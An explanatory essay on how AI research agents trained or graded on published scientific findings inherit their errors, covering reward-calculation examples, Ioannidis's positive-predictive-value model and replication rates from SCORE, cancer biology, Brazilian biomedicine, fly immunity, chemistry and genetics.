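# Training automated researchers on published findings that may be wrong

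## How published findings enter the training of a research agent

A research agent is an AI system that reads papers, proposes hypotheses, runs analyses or experiments, and reports the results. Developers train these agents on the scientific literature, and increasingly also use it to grade the agents' work, rewarding answers that agree with a paper. A reported result used as the correct answer is called a published label. This grading is only as reliable as the papers, and many findings fail when other researchers test them again. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested 274 published claims, and only about half held up.

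### One question and its published answer

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) is a set of yes/no/maybe questions built from the abstracts of biomedical papers. Its sample question asks whether taking statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) before coronary bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that often follows the operation. The answer marked correct is "yes", based on *Do Preoperative Statins Reduce Atrial Fibrillation after Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting?* (Sakamoto, Watanabe and Satou, 2011). That study used the past records of 203 patients at one hospital. Atrial fibrillation developed in 16% of the 77 patients on statins and 33% of the 126 who took none.

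Suppose a developer asks an agent this question during training. The agent answers "yes", a program checks this against the answer key and awards a point, and the agent becomes a little more likely to answer "yes" next time.

Later evidence points the other way. *The Role of Statins in the Management of Patients*, a review, notes that STICS, a randomised trial of the statin rosuvastatin in 1,922 heart-surgery patients, found no protection. Atrial fibrillation developed in 21.1% of patients on the drug and 20.5% of those on placebo. NICE, England's guideline body, pooled 22 randomised trials in its evidence review *Statins for preventing atrial fibrillation after cardiothoracic surgery* (2020) and still found about a third fewer cases with statins (relative risk 0.65). But its committee concluded that many small, poor-quality trials were driving that figure, and gave more weight to the newer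 and larger trials, which showed no benefit. Since 2021 NICE has advised against starting statins solely for this purpose. An agent that answered "no" in training would have scored zero even though its answer agreed with the guideline.

Jin and colleagues thought the rate of wrong labels in their expert-annotated questions could be as low as 1%. That figure covers mistakes by the two annotators who read the abstracts, but not errors in the abstracts themselves. Such errors do little harm in the original benchmark, because the model sees the abstract without its conclusion and has to work out what the data support. A label of "yes" is fair if the reported data support it. If the model is given the question without the abstract, the same label becomes a claim about patients.

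### How a score changes the agent

Reinforcement learning is training by score. For each question the model produces a group of answers, and a verifier (the program, answer key or model that decides whether an output earns reward) scores each one. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. In the common version that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) sets out, a correct final answer scores 1 and any other scores 0, and the size of the push on each answer depends on its advantage:

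advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If the agent answers the statin question "yes" six times and "no" twice, the average score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each "yes" gets an advantage of +0.58 and each "no" gets −1.73. Training therefore discourages each "no" more strongly than it encourages each "yes", and the calculation would be the same whether or not statins work.

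Earlier systems took the score from a second model trained on human preferences. Developers have since moved towards fixed rules that check the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) traces this shift through DeepSeek-R1 and Tulu 3, two openly described training recipes. The same paper treats answer matching on open-ended questions as a noisy signal. In its experiments, a reward for exact matches alone did worst of three designs, even when performance was measured by exact matches, while a reward with partial credit for overlapping words did better. Partial credit helps when a correct answer is worded differently from the answer key, but not when the key itself is wrong, because the agent then learns the error even if the matching works perfectly.

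### Four entry points

Published findings first enter as training text. Before any scoring, a language model learns to predict large amounts of writing, including papers. BioBERT, the model that Jin and colleagues adapted for their questions, had trained on PubMed abstracts and full-text biomedical articles. At this stage the statin conclusion is one sentence among millions, along with any published findings that contradict it.

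An agent can also encounter a finding in a paper it retrieves while working, and a lot then depends on which paper it retrieves. An agent that searched for statins and bypass surgery might find a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of 12 randomised trials with a 58% reduction in atrial fibrillation, or it might find the STICS trial, which found no reduction. The statin review mentions both within a few lines. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that search favours positive findings, because a query phrased as a hypothesis resembles the abstracts that support it more than the records of failed attempts. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. An agent that retrieved only the older literature would find a coherent, well-cited effect and miss the large multi-laboratory study that found little support for it.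 The agent could then propose interventions based on the effect, even though every reference it cited was real. Each step in this scenario is ordinary, but Chauhan did not measure it in a deployed system.

In the statin case, a finding serves as an answer key, and such keys are easy to make in bulk. Besides their 1,000 hand-labelled questions, Jin and colleagues generated 211,300 more by turning paper titles into questions, with the answer "no" if the title's verb was negated and "yes" otherwise. They meant these questions for pre-training and described the labels, 92.8% of which were "yes", as noisy. More recently, Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues (2026), in *BioAlchemy*, drew 345,000 questions from 77,700 research articles specifically for reinforcement learning, nearly all with answers that a program can check by exact match.

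Finally, a finding can be part of the criteria used to grade an agent's work. Much research output, such as a proposal or a literature review, has no single correct answer, so developers use a rubric judge, a language model that scores the work against written criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), one model wrote criteria for each of about 20,000 medical prompts, and a second model scored the answers to produce the reward. Published findings influence such criteria through the training text of the model that writes them. A developer could also write a finding directly into a rubric, such as "states that preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation". Either way, the agent never sees the source, and an error is harder to trace than one in an answer key.

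One finding can enter by all four routes at once. When a developer sees that the agent's answer, the paper it cites, the answer key and the judge all agree, all four may depend on data from the same 203 patients.

### Reproducibility, robustness and replicability

Researchers can check a finding in several ways, which test different things. The definitions here follow the Center for Open Science's *SCORE* programme, a large effort to assess claims in the social and behavioural sciences.

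Reproducibility means getting the reported result again from the same data and analysis. For the statin study, that would mean taking the hospital's 203 records, repeating Sakamoto and colleagues' comparison, and getting 16% and 33%. The figures in the abstract pass a crude version of this test, since 16% of 77 plus 33% of 126 is about 54, the number of patients it reports with postoperative atrial fibrillation.

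A finding is robust if other defensible analyses of the same data lead to the same conclusion. The statin result looks less secure by this standard. The simple comparison of the two groups gave a p-value of 0.005, meaning there would be a 0.5% chance of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing. After adjustment for other patient characteristics, the p-value was 0.05 and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.107 to 0.998, where 1 would mean no effect. Slightly different adjustments could give an interval that includes 1.

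Replicability means getting a consistent result when researchers study the same question with new data. STICS tested roughly the same question in new patients, and the effect did not appear.

A finding can pass the first check but fail the last. Rerunning the hospital's analysis would show that the calculations were correct, but not whether the patients on statins were healthier to begin with. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) similarly describes reproducing a paper's stated numbers as a basic integrity check that is necessary but far from enough to establish that the claim is right.

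### How likely a published positive finding is to be true

The significance threshold, written α and usually set at 0.05, is the p-value below which researchers count a result as positive. It is also how often a test of a nonexistent effect comes out positive by chance. Statistical power, written 1 − β, is the probability that a study detects an effect that does exist. Power rises with the number of participants and with the effect size, which is how large the effect is. In the statin study, the effect size was a drop from 33% to 16%. A study that detects no effect has a null result.

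Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to get written up and published more often than null ones. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* estimated that 89.6% of the claims in a sample of 200 papers were statistically significant.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, combined these quantities into the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive findings that are true. Let R be the prior odds, meaning the number of true relationships among those a field tests divided by the number of false ones. Then:

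PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

The numerator counts true relationships that studies detect, and the denominator adds the false ones that cross the significance threshold by chance. A positive finding is more likely true than false when power times R exceeds α.

Ioannidis then added bias, u: the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers nevertheless report as positive, through selective reporting, flexible analysis or poor design. The formula becomes:

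PPV = ([1 − β]R + uβR) / (R + α − βR + u − uα + uβR)

A hypothetical field tests 1,000 hypotheses with R = 0.25, so 200 are true and 800 are false. Its studies have a power of 0.5 and a significance threshold of 0.05.

| | Hypotheses tested | Positive findings, no bias | Positive findings, u = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True relationship | 200 | 100 | 120 |
| No relationship | 800 | 40 | 192 |
| PPV | | 71% | 38% |

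Without bias, studies detect half of the true relationships and 5% of the false ones come up positive, so 100 of 140 findings are true. With u = 0.2, a fifth of the remaining negatives turn into reported positives. That adds 20 from the 100 missed true relationships and 152 from the 760 correctly negative ones. Bias does its damage because there are so many more of the latter. In effect it raises power from 50% to 60% and the false-positive rate from 5% to 24%. (Anyone rebuilding the calculation from the original paper's table should use Ioannidis (2022), in *Correction*, which restores missing parentheses in one cell. The formula is unaffected.)

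Unpublished null results do a different kind of harm, which arises when several teams test the same idea and readers hear only from the one that got a positive result. Ioannidis also gives a formula for this case. With five teams, no bias, and the same R, power and threshold, the PPV falls from 71% to 52%. Hiding null results does not change the PPV of a lone study's positive finding, since the formula for that case counts only positives.

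These figures depend heavily on R and u, which nobody observes directly. In a reply also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) accepted that false claims are more common than many suspect but called the proof partly circular, because the model allows studies to supply only modest evidence. The worked example supports their objection. With u = 0.2, even a study with perfect power multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only 1/0.24, or about four, however small its p-value, so the choice of u settles much of the answer in advance. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* addresses a separate limitation, which is that the model sorts hypotheses into true and false when real effects come in all sizes. The claim that a statin works would count as true even if the drug prevented only one case in a thousand, which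 would be of little use to a surgeon. The formula is best used with a range of values for u, to see which inputs matter and how much.

### What a failed replication does to a label

A failed replication should lower confidence in the original finding, but it does not prove the finding false. The size of the drop depends largely on the power of the new study. If the effect has a 71% probability of being real, as in the table, and an unbiased replication with power 0.5 finds nothing, the probability falls only to 57%, because such a study misses half of all true effects. With power 0.95, it falls to 12%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, showed that successful replication raises the PPV. In the biased version of the example, one successful unbiased replication with power 0.5 raises it from 38% to 86%.

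All of this assumes that both studies tested the same thing, which is often disputed. Sakamoto and colleagues looked at patients already on statins before surgery. STICS assigned patients to rosuvastatin or placebo shortly before surgery, and about a third of them had been taking a statin until then. The statin review adds that trials of another statin, atorvastatin, did show a large reduction, and that the reason for the difference is mainly unknown. So the two results could in principle both be correct. NICE's committee decided against statins because it judged that the larger trials were also of better quality, which doesn't follow merely from one study contradicting another.

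If a developer changed the answer key for the statin question from "yes" to "no" based on STICS alone, the new label would be overconfident too. The evidence supports a probability, which an exact-match key can't represent.

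## Estimating how reliable each field's findings are

To estimate how likely a published label is to be correct, a developer needs a base rate, which is how often findings of that kind hold up when researchers test them again. Several projects have measured such rates by repeating a selection of published studies and counting the successes. Their results range from under 5% to over 90%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between kinds of research, but a lot of it comes from how each project chose its findings and what it counted as a success.

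### The SCORE replications

SCORE's replication paper, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. (Other SCORE papers cover reruns and reanalyses of the original data, and forecasts of which claims would replicate.) The researchers randomly sampled papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 54 well-known journals in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. They made 1,500 papers eligible for replication. Teams started work on 198 of these and completed 164, testing 274 claims. Every claim was a positive result backed by a statistical test.

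Teams used the original materials where they could, and reviewers checked each plan in advance. The median power to detect an effect as large as the original was 99.6%. A replication succeeded if it found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 49.3% of papers replicated (95% confidence interval 43.8 to 54.7%). Another 40.4% showed no significant effect, and 9.7% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Success rates were similar whether teams collected new data (47.8%) or found existing data that the original study had not used (51.4%).

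The success rate was higher when counted by claim, at 55.1% (151 of 274). The paper-level figure weights every paper equally, so a paper with one success out of two claims counts as half a success. A developer who takes several labels from each paper also has to choose between weighting by label and weighting by paper, since labels from one paper share its data and its flaws.

The effects were also smaller in the replications, where the median correlation was 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the typical share fell from about 6% to about 1%.

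Some shrinkage is to be expected when journals publish mostly significant results. Suppose the true correlation is 0.10. In a study with 206 participants, the median for the original papers, the observed correlation must be at least about 0.14 to be significant, which happens only about 30% of the time. Any study of that size that reports a significant effect has therefore overstated it, even if the researchers did nothing wrong. An agent that learns effect sizes from such papers will overestimate them, even for real effects.

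### From a replication rate to a probability

A replication rate is not the same as a PPV, because replications miss some true effects and confirm some false ones. At a threshold of 0.05, a test of a nonexistent effect comes out significant in the original direction 2.5% of the time. So:

replication rate = PPV × power + (1 − PPV) × 0.025

which rearranges to:

PPV = (replication rate − 0.025) / (power − 0.025)

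The PPV estimate depends on the replications' power to detect effects at their true size, which nobody knows. If the true effects were as large as the original papers reported, the SCORE replications had an average power of about 93%, and the PPV is 52%. If the true effects were nearer to a correlation of 0.10, a replication with the median sample of 545 participants had a power of only about 65%. The PPV is then 75%, because many of the failed replications would have missed real effects.

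If half of the original effects did not exist, chance alone would produce a significant effect in the opposite direction in only about 1% of papers, but 9.7% had one. Some effects may reverse in a different population, or small biases in the data may reach significance when samples are large. If such causes produce significant results that support the original claim as often as results that contradict it, then 9.7 points of the 49.3% are spurious too, and the two estimates fall to 43% and 61%.

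So a replication rate of about half is compatible with a PPV from 43% to 75%. A starting probability of 0.5 or 0.6 would be reasonable for a yes/no label from this literature, but 0.9 would be too high. The calculation also counts a correlation of 0.10 as a true effect, although a label that called that effect large would be wrong.

### What counts as a success

The SCORE researchers applied thirteen criteria to the same replications. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* gives success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%.

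The lowest rate comes from checking whether the original effect size lies within the replication's 95% confidence interval. This test is demanding when the original effect is inflated, and it also counts a replication as a failure if the effect is much larger than first reported. The highest rate comes from pooling the original and new data and checking whether the combined result is significant. This test is lenient because the pooled data include the original study, which was already significant. The researchers suggest using it only when it is safe to assume that publication bias played no part. Their own overall judgements had a correlation of 0.98 with statistical significance.

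The choice of criterion can change the replication rate just as much in genetics. *Genome-wide rare variant analysis for thousands of phenotypes in over 70,000 exomes* took 39 links between genes and traits found in one group of people and tested them in a second, smaller group. All 39 effects (100%) pointed in the same direction in both groups, 32 (82%) were significant at 0.05 in the second group, and 18 (46%) passed a stricter threshold that allowed for the number of tests.

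For training purposes, the best criterion is the one that matches the information in the label. If the label gives only the existence and direction of an effect, significance in the same direction is a fair test. If it includes a number, such as a percentage reduction in risk, the relevant figure is the much lower rate at which effect sizes agree. A developer who applies the 49.3% figure to numerical labels will overestimate their reliability.

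### Cancer biology

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published from 2010 to 2012. It completed 50 of them, from 23 papers, and *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports on those 50. Many of the original papers did not describe their methods in enough detail to follow, and some authors did not share data or materials.

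Those experiments contained 158 separate effects. Where the original paper gave a positive effect as a number, 43% of replications (42 of 97) were significant in the same direction. If the original results were accurate, the rate should have been about 87%, given the experiments' statistical power. The median effect in the replications was 85% smaller than in the original papers.

The project also scored each replication on five criteria and called it a success if it met at least three. By this measure, 40% of positive effects and 80% of null effects (12 of 15) replicated. This might mean that null findings in an answer key deserve more trust than positive ones. But 15 null effects is a very small sample, and SCORE can't test this because it covered only positive claims.

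The unfinished experiments leave more uncertainty than any confidence interval shows. About a quarter of the planned experiments produced results. If 40% of those replicated, the true rate for the planned set could be anywhere from about 10%, if none of the others would have replicated, to about 84%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but the project can't show where the true rate falls between them. Experiments with clear methods and cooperative authors were easier to complete, and they may also have been more reliable.

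Errington and colleagues mention two earlier reports from drug companies with even lower success rates. Bayer replicated 25% of the findings it tried, and Amgen 11%. Both companies published very little about which studies they repeated or how, so outsiders can't tell whether the failures came from problems with the original work or with the repeats.

### Brazilian biomedicine

Replication projects in biology have often picked prominent papers. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative instead selected experiments at random from Brazilian biomedical papers published from 1998 to 2017. It included only experiments that used one of three common methods: a dye test of cell survival, a measure of gene activity, or a maze test of anxiety in rodents. It left out experiments that would cost more than about $1,300 per replication or that needed materials no supplier sold.

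The Initiative assigned each of 60 experiments to three laboratories, which worked without seeing the original results. They carried out 143 of the 180 planned replications, covering 56 experiments. A committee that also could not see the results then judged whether each replication was a valid test. It rejected 53, often because the laboratory had departed from its protocol, which left 90 replications of 45 experiments.

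Between 20% and 44% of experiments replicated, depending on which of the Initiative's five criteria was used. The 20% figure counts replications that were statistically significant in the original direction. The 44% figure counts experiments whose original result fell within the range that the replications would predict for a further study. The laboratories' own opinion was that 42% of experiments had replicated, partly because many of them accepted any effect in the original direction. The median difference between the two groups was 80% in the original papers and 8% in the replications.

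Low power explains some of the failures. Measurements varied more in the replications than in the original experiments, so many replications had less power than planned. Among the 35 experiments with adequate power, the replication rate judged by statistical significance was still only 26%, compared with 20% overall. Replications of the same experiment also differed considerably from each other, though less than they differed from the original. The problem therefore seems to lie partly in the published results and partly in the difficulty of getting these methods to work the same way in two laboratories.

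The Initiative's numbers have changed since it first released them. eLife's *How replicable is biomedical science in Brazil?*, an interview with the coordinating team, gave a range of 15 to 45%, based on 97 valid replications. The team later found mistakes in the data it had compiled and corrected 26 of the 143 replications. A developer who stores replication outcomes as training data should record which version they came from.

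The Brazilian project cost about 1.2 million reais, or $208,000, according to the same interview. That is about $1,450 per completed replication and $3,700 per experiment. Measuring a rate near 50% to within ten percentage points requires a random sample of about 96 findings, which would cost around $360,000 at $3,700 each. A large developer could afford this, but the estimate is based on simple experiments chosen partly because they were cheap.

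### Fly immunity

ReproSci, a project on fruit fly immunity, assessed published claims mainly by reading the literature. Two specialists extracted 1,006 major claims from 400 papers published between 1959 and 2011 and compared each with later work. They classed 61% as verified and 7% as challenged. Another 24% had never been tested, and most of the rest were partly verified.

These totals include experiments that the project ran on 45 claims nobody had followed up. Of those claims, 38 failed. The 45 were not a random sample. The researchers picked 31 because they looked suspicious, and all of them failed. They picked the other 14 because they were easy to test, and seven failed.

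About 84% of the claims already tested in the literature had held up, compared with 16% of those tested in the project's new experiments. The reviews published with *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreplicability*, the project's main paper, discuss this gap. One reviewer pointed out that the selection of suspicious claims could explain it, but that confirmation bias could too, since researchers may tend to find what earlier papers reported or to publish only when they agree. The raters were also not fully independent, as one had co-written 44 of the 400 papers.

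If every verified claim is correct, and half of the 240 untested claims are too, in line with the seven out of 14, about 73% of all the claims would be right. This estimate is generous because it assumes published confirmations are correct.

The untested 24% of claims are a particular hazard for someone building an answer key. A filter that removes every claim with a contradicting paper would remove the 7% but keep the untested claims. The remaining claims would look reliable, although nobody had checked a large share of them.

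### Synthetic chemistry and machine learning

Chemistry has an unusual source of evidence in *Organic Syntheses*, a journal that checks procedures before it prints them. The ACS Division of Organic Chemistry's page *Organic Syntheses* sets out the rule: someone in an editor's laboratory must repeat each reaction successfully at least twice. According to Bergman and Danheiser (2016), in *Reproducibility in Chemical Research*, the journal rejected 7.5% of the articles submitted between 2010 and 2016, about one in 13, because an editor's laboratory could not get close enough to the reported yield or selectivity. (Yield is how much product a reaction gives, and selectivity is how far it favours the intended product over others.)

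This is a favourable sample. Authors know the journal will check their work, and they can help if the editors run into trouble. The editors also screen procedures strictly before anyone tries them in the laboratory, according to Depth-First's *Solving Organic Chemistry's Oldest Problem* (2013), which puts the historical failure rate at 3 to 12%. The instructions are also far more detailed than usual. Danheiser (2025), in *Instructions for Authors*, contrasts them with typical procedures in other journals, which organic chemists often find frustrating to repeat. The failure rate elsewhere is therefore probably higher than 7.5%, but these figures don't show by how much.

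The check also differs from those in psychology or medicine because an editor's laboratory follows a recipe and compares the product with the description, without a significance test or a sample of patients. Bergman and Danheiser think complete failures are rare in chemistry, but trouble matching the exact yield is common. If they are right, labels for which compound a reaction produces are more trustworthy than labels for its exact yield, and an agent graded on predicted yields would be learning from the less reliable labels.

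In 2005, Ioannidis predicted that fewer findings would be true in fields where analytical methods are still experimental and researchers report only the best results. Such fields have a high u, the bias term in his formula. He gave artificial intelligence methods as an example, but he didn't measure a rate for machine learning. His argument is plausible, but a developer must choose a value for u to turn it into a probability. Because machine-learning experiments run on computers, rerunning those from a random sample of the papers in question, with fresh test data, would often be easier than borrowing a rate from psychology or biology.

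### Two ways of linking genes to disease

The sharpest contrast is within a single field, genetics. A genetic variant is a place in the DNA where people differ, and researchers have looked for variants that affect disease in two main ways. In a candidate-gene study, they choose a gene that biological theory suggests is important and test a few of its variants at the usual p-value threshold of 0.05. In a genome-wide study, they test a very large number of variants with no prior theory and accept a result only if its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million.

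Ioannidis worked through an example in which researchers test 100,000 variants for a link with schizophrenia and ten of the links are real. The prior odds R are 1 in 10,000. With a power of 60% and a threshold of 0.05, a positive finding has a PPV of 0.12%, because the tests also produce about 5,000 false positives. In a later reply to critics, Ioannidis pointed out that the formula works with any threshold. Changing only the threshold, to 5 × 10⁻⁸, raises the PPV to 99.9%.

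Candidate-gene studies usually had much less power than 60%. The review *The Genetics of Major Depression* lists meta-analyses of candidate genes with power ranging from about 6% to 66%, and the individual studies they pooled would have had less. The table assumes 10% power throughout.

| Type of study | Prior odds R | Threshold α | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate gene, if theory is no better than a random pick | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.02% |
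| Candidate gene, if theory improves the odds a hundredfold | 1 in 100 | 0.05 | 2% |
| Genome-wide | 1 in 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 99.5% |

Because of its strict threshold, the genome-wide study needs about 40 times as many participants as the candidate-gene study to keep the power at 10%.

The replication record points in the same direction as these results. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of associations between genes and common diseases. Of the 166 associations that had been studied at least three times, only six (3.6%) replicated consistently. Consistent replication is hard for small studies to achieve, so the share of true associations could be higher.

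Later work on depression suggests that it isn't much higher there. One meta-analysis in *The Genetics of Major Depression* pooled 39 studies of a variant in the serotonin transporter gene and found a small but significant effect (odds ratio 1.09, p = 0.007). From this, a careful developer might have written "yes" in an answer key. *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019) then tested the 18 candidate genes that researchers had studied at least ten times each for depression, using samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. It found no clear evidence for any of them, and as a group they were no more closely associated with depression than other genes. Theory had not improved the odds, which puts these studies nearer the first row of the table than the second.

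Reviews still draw on the old approach. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* covers studies of whether particular variants change the relation between exercise and depression. It notes that the risk of depression is now known to be spread across a great many variants with tiny effects, and considers any one of them statistically unlikely to produce a large, dependable interaction. An agent reading the underlying studies one at a time would see plausible mechanisms with significant p-values.

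Genome-wide findings have replicated far more often. *Reproducibility in the UK biobank of genome-wide significant signals* (O'Sullivan and Ioannidis, 2021) checked 6,289 variants from earlier genome-wide studies against data from UK Biobank, a large British health database. A variant counted as replicated only if its p-value was again below 5 × 10⁻⁸ and its effect was in the same direction, and 85.0% met both conditions. The rate was 94.8% for traits measured on a scale, such as blood pressure, and 58.1% for yes/no diagnoses, perhaps because health records define diseases less precisely than instruments measure traits. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so the 6,289 are not all separate discoveries.

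Other comparisons gave similar results. *LabWAS*, which used laboratory test results from health records, replicated 982 of 1,313 known associations (74.8%). The rate was higher for associations that several papers had already reported. *Ratio-Driven Lipoprotein Mapping Refines Genetic Pathways of Cardiometabolic Risk* replicated 140 of the 163 associations (85.9%) for which it had statistical power above 80%. This estimate is somewhat favourable because the associations were in regions of the genome that researchers had already linked to blood fats.

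A much lower figure comes from *Replication of Known and Identification of Novel Associations in Biobank-Scale Datasets* (Tkachenko, Changalidis and colleagues, 2024), which compared UK Biobank with FinnGen, a Finnish database, and found that the two shared only 9.5% of 37,148 variants. But that total includes every variant that reached significance in either database or in the two combined. A variant counts as unshared if one database had too few patients to detect it, so the 9.5% measures overlap between lists and is weak evidence of how many of the findings are false.

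A strict threshold only partly explains the success of genome-wide studies. Suppose biased reporting turned one in a thousand negative tests into a claimed finding (u = 0.001). With the prior odds and power in the table, the PPV of a genome-wide study would drop from 99.5% to 1%, because a thousandth of a huge number of tests is still a lot of false findings. If the assumed odds are roughly right, a replication rate of 85% rules out bias anywhere near that large. Bias is probably low because genome-wide studies apply one fixed analysis to every variant, which leaves researchers little room to pick a favourable result.

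### Does reliability depend on the field?

The SCORE results offer little support for giving each discipline a single reliability figure and applying it to every label from that discipline. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports the following replication rates by discipline, counting a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original.

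| Discipline | Papers replicated | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 13 | 63.1% |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% |
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% |
| Business | 36 | 47.2% |
| Economics | 24 | 42.5% |

Economics has the lowest replication rate, but the differences between disciplines are well within what chance would produce (p = 0.76). A rough 95% interval runs from 23% to 62% for economics (24 papers) and from 37% to 89% for education (13 papers). A test on samples this small could easily miss a real difference of 15 or 20 points, so the result doesn't show that the disciplines are equally reliable. But this evidence is too weak to justify trusting an economics label less than an education label.

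The results varied more by criterion than by discipline. They differed by up to 21 percentage points across disciplines and by up to 46 across the thirteen criteria, which were applied to largely the same papers.

Differences within fields can be even larger. In the cancer project, 54% of positive effects from experiments without animals replicated by statistical significance, compared with 12% from animal experiments. Errington and colleagues attributed this mainly to the smaller effects in the original animal experiments, and concluded that the size of the original effect predicted replication better than the type of experiment did. Among the genome-wide findings that O'Sullivan and Ioannidis checked, 94% of those for coronary artery disease replicated, compared with 53% of those for eczema.

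Comparisons between projects are harder to interpret because several things change at once. The replication rate, judged by statistical significance in the original direction, was 49% in SCORE, 43% in the cancer project and 20% in the Brazilian project. The last two both tested laboratory biology, yet their rates differ more than those of the cancer project and SCORE, which tested the social sciences. The cancer project used prominent papers, consulted their authors and hired professional laboratories for much of the work. The Brazilian project drew on the ordinary literature and gave its laboratories only the information in the papers. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

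Reliability differs sharply between groups of findings, but discipline is a poor predictor of it. The clearest divide in this evidence is between candidate-gene and genome-wide studies, which address the same diseases and often appear in the same journals. They differ in sample size, significance threshold and how much freedom researchers have to choose their analysis. A developer can look up the sample size and significance threshold for individual papers and make a fair guess at how much freedom the researchers had.

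Labels should be grouped by type of study before they are assigned a probability. The starting figure should come from the project with the most similar methods and success criterion, and the range around it should be wide if the match is loose. If no project is similar, as with most of chemistry and machine learning, testing a random sample of the labels would give a better estimate than any row in the table below.

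| Field | Sample | Criterion for success | Rate | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social and behavioural sciences | SCORE: 164 papers, 274 positive claims | Significant, same pattern | 49.3% of papers | Other criteria give 28.6% to 74.8% |
| Economics | 24 of the SCORE papers | Significant, same pattern | 42.5% | Rough 95% interval of 23% to 62% |
| Cancer biology | 97 positive effects from high-impact papers | At least three of five criteria | 40% | Only 50 of 193 planned experiments completed |
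| Biomedicine in Brazil | 45 experiments using three common methods | Five separate criteria | 20% to 44% | Many replications had low power |
| Fly immunity, mainly from the literature | 1,006 claims from 400 papers | Later evidence agrees | 61% verified, 7% challenged, 24% untested | Relies on what researchers chose to test and publish |
| Fly immunity, new experiments | 45 previously untested claims | New experiment agrees | 16% | Researchers chose 31 of the 45 because they looked suspicious |
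| Synthetic chemistry | Articles submitted to *Organic Syntheses*, 2010–2016 | Yield and selectivity close to those reported | 7.5% failed | Unusually detailed procedures, and authors expected the check |
| Genetics, candidate genes | 166 associations with at least three studies each | Consistent replication | 3.6% | Small studies also miss real associations |
| Genetics, genome-wide | 6,289 variants across nine traits | p below 5 × 10⁻⁸ again, same direction | 85.0% | Only 58.1% for yes/no diagnoses |

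## What a model learns to believe from a selective literature

An agent trained on a literature may have beliefs that don't match that literature's base rate. For practical purposes, its beliefs are the answers it gives about whether an effect exists, how large it is and how likely it is to be real.

An agent can believe in an effect that doesn't exist, overestimate one that does, or be too confident. These errors need different remedies. Suppose an agent predicts a correlation of 0.25 for a claim like those in SCORE and gives the effect a 60% chance of being real. That confidence is reasonable, but even if the effect is real, it is probably smaller than 0.25. Making the agent less confident would not correct its estimate of the size, and neither would removing false claims from its training text, because papers overstate real effects too.

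### From journals to training text

The hypothetical field from earlier has 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true. With u = 0.2, its studies produce 312 positive results and 688 null ones. If researchers publish every positive result but only a tenth of the null ones, the literature contains 312 positive findings and 69 null ones, so 82% are positive. If later papers mention each positive finding ten times and each null finding twice, 96% of the mentions are positive. A model trained to predict this text therefore learns from a record in which the field's ideas succeed almost every time.

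The publication and mention rates in this example are invented, but the process is real. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, in which researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results. Lee also cites a comparison in psychology, where 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results but only 44% of registered reports did. (Journals accept registered reports before the results are known.)

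Later papers then repeat the positive findings. Begley and Ellis, in *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* (2012), describe Amgen's failed attempts to confirm landmark cancer studies. Some of these studies had led to hundreds of other papers, which built on the original observation without testing it. A failed replication is often a single paper published years later. Even a retraction may not stop the repetition, since Chauhan cites evidence that retracted papers are often still cited positively.

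Repeating a claim can make a model favor it even when the source is weak. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) pairs of conflicting claims about fictional people, places and products. Eleven preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference. The experiment tested text in the prompt, so its results apply more directly to retrieval than to training. An agent is in a similar position when it retrieves ten papers that repeat a finding and one that contradicts it, and the ten may all rest on the same data.

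The agent may not retrieve the contradicting paper. Chauhan cites work showing that negative findings are less likely to appear in titles, abstracts and keywords, the parts that literature searches usually cover.

Selection also distorts effect sizes. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates this by treating the results of many studies of one question as a bell curve and deleting some of the lower half. The remaining results have a higher average and are closer together, so the literature also looks more precise than it is. Large effects barely change because few of their results were deleted. Small effects, which are the most common, change the most.

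The same researchers looked for signs of this selection in models' writing. They gave 26 models the background and research question from recent preprints, asked for hypotheses, and used a classifier to find those that predicted no effect, no relationship or no difference. Scientists seldom proposed such hypotheses, and every model, including two that could search the web, proposed them even less often. Bao and colleagues think the shortage of null results in the training data is the simplest explanation. They did not test it against other explanations, such as later training that favours interesting suggestions.

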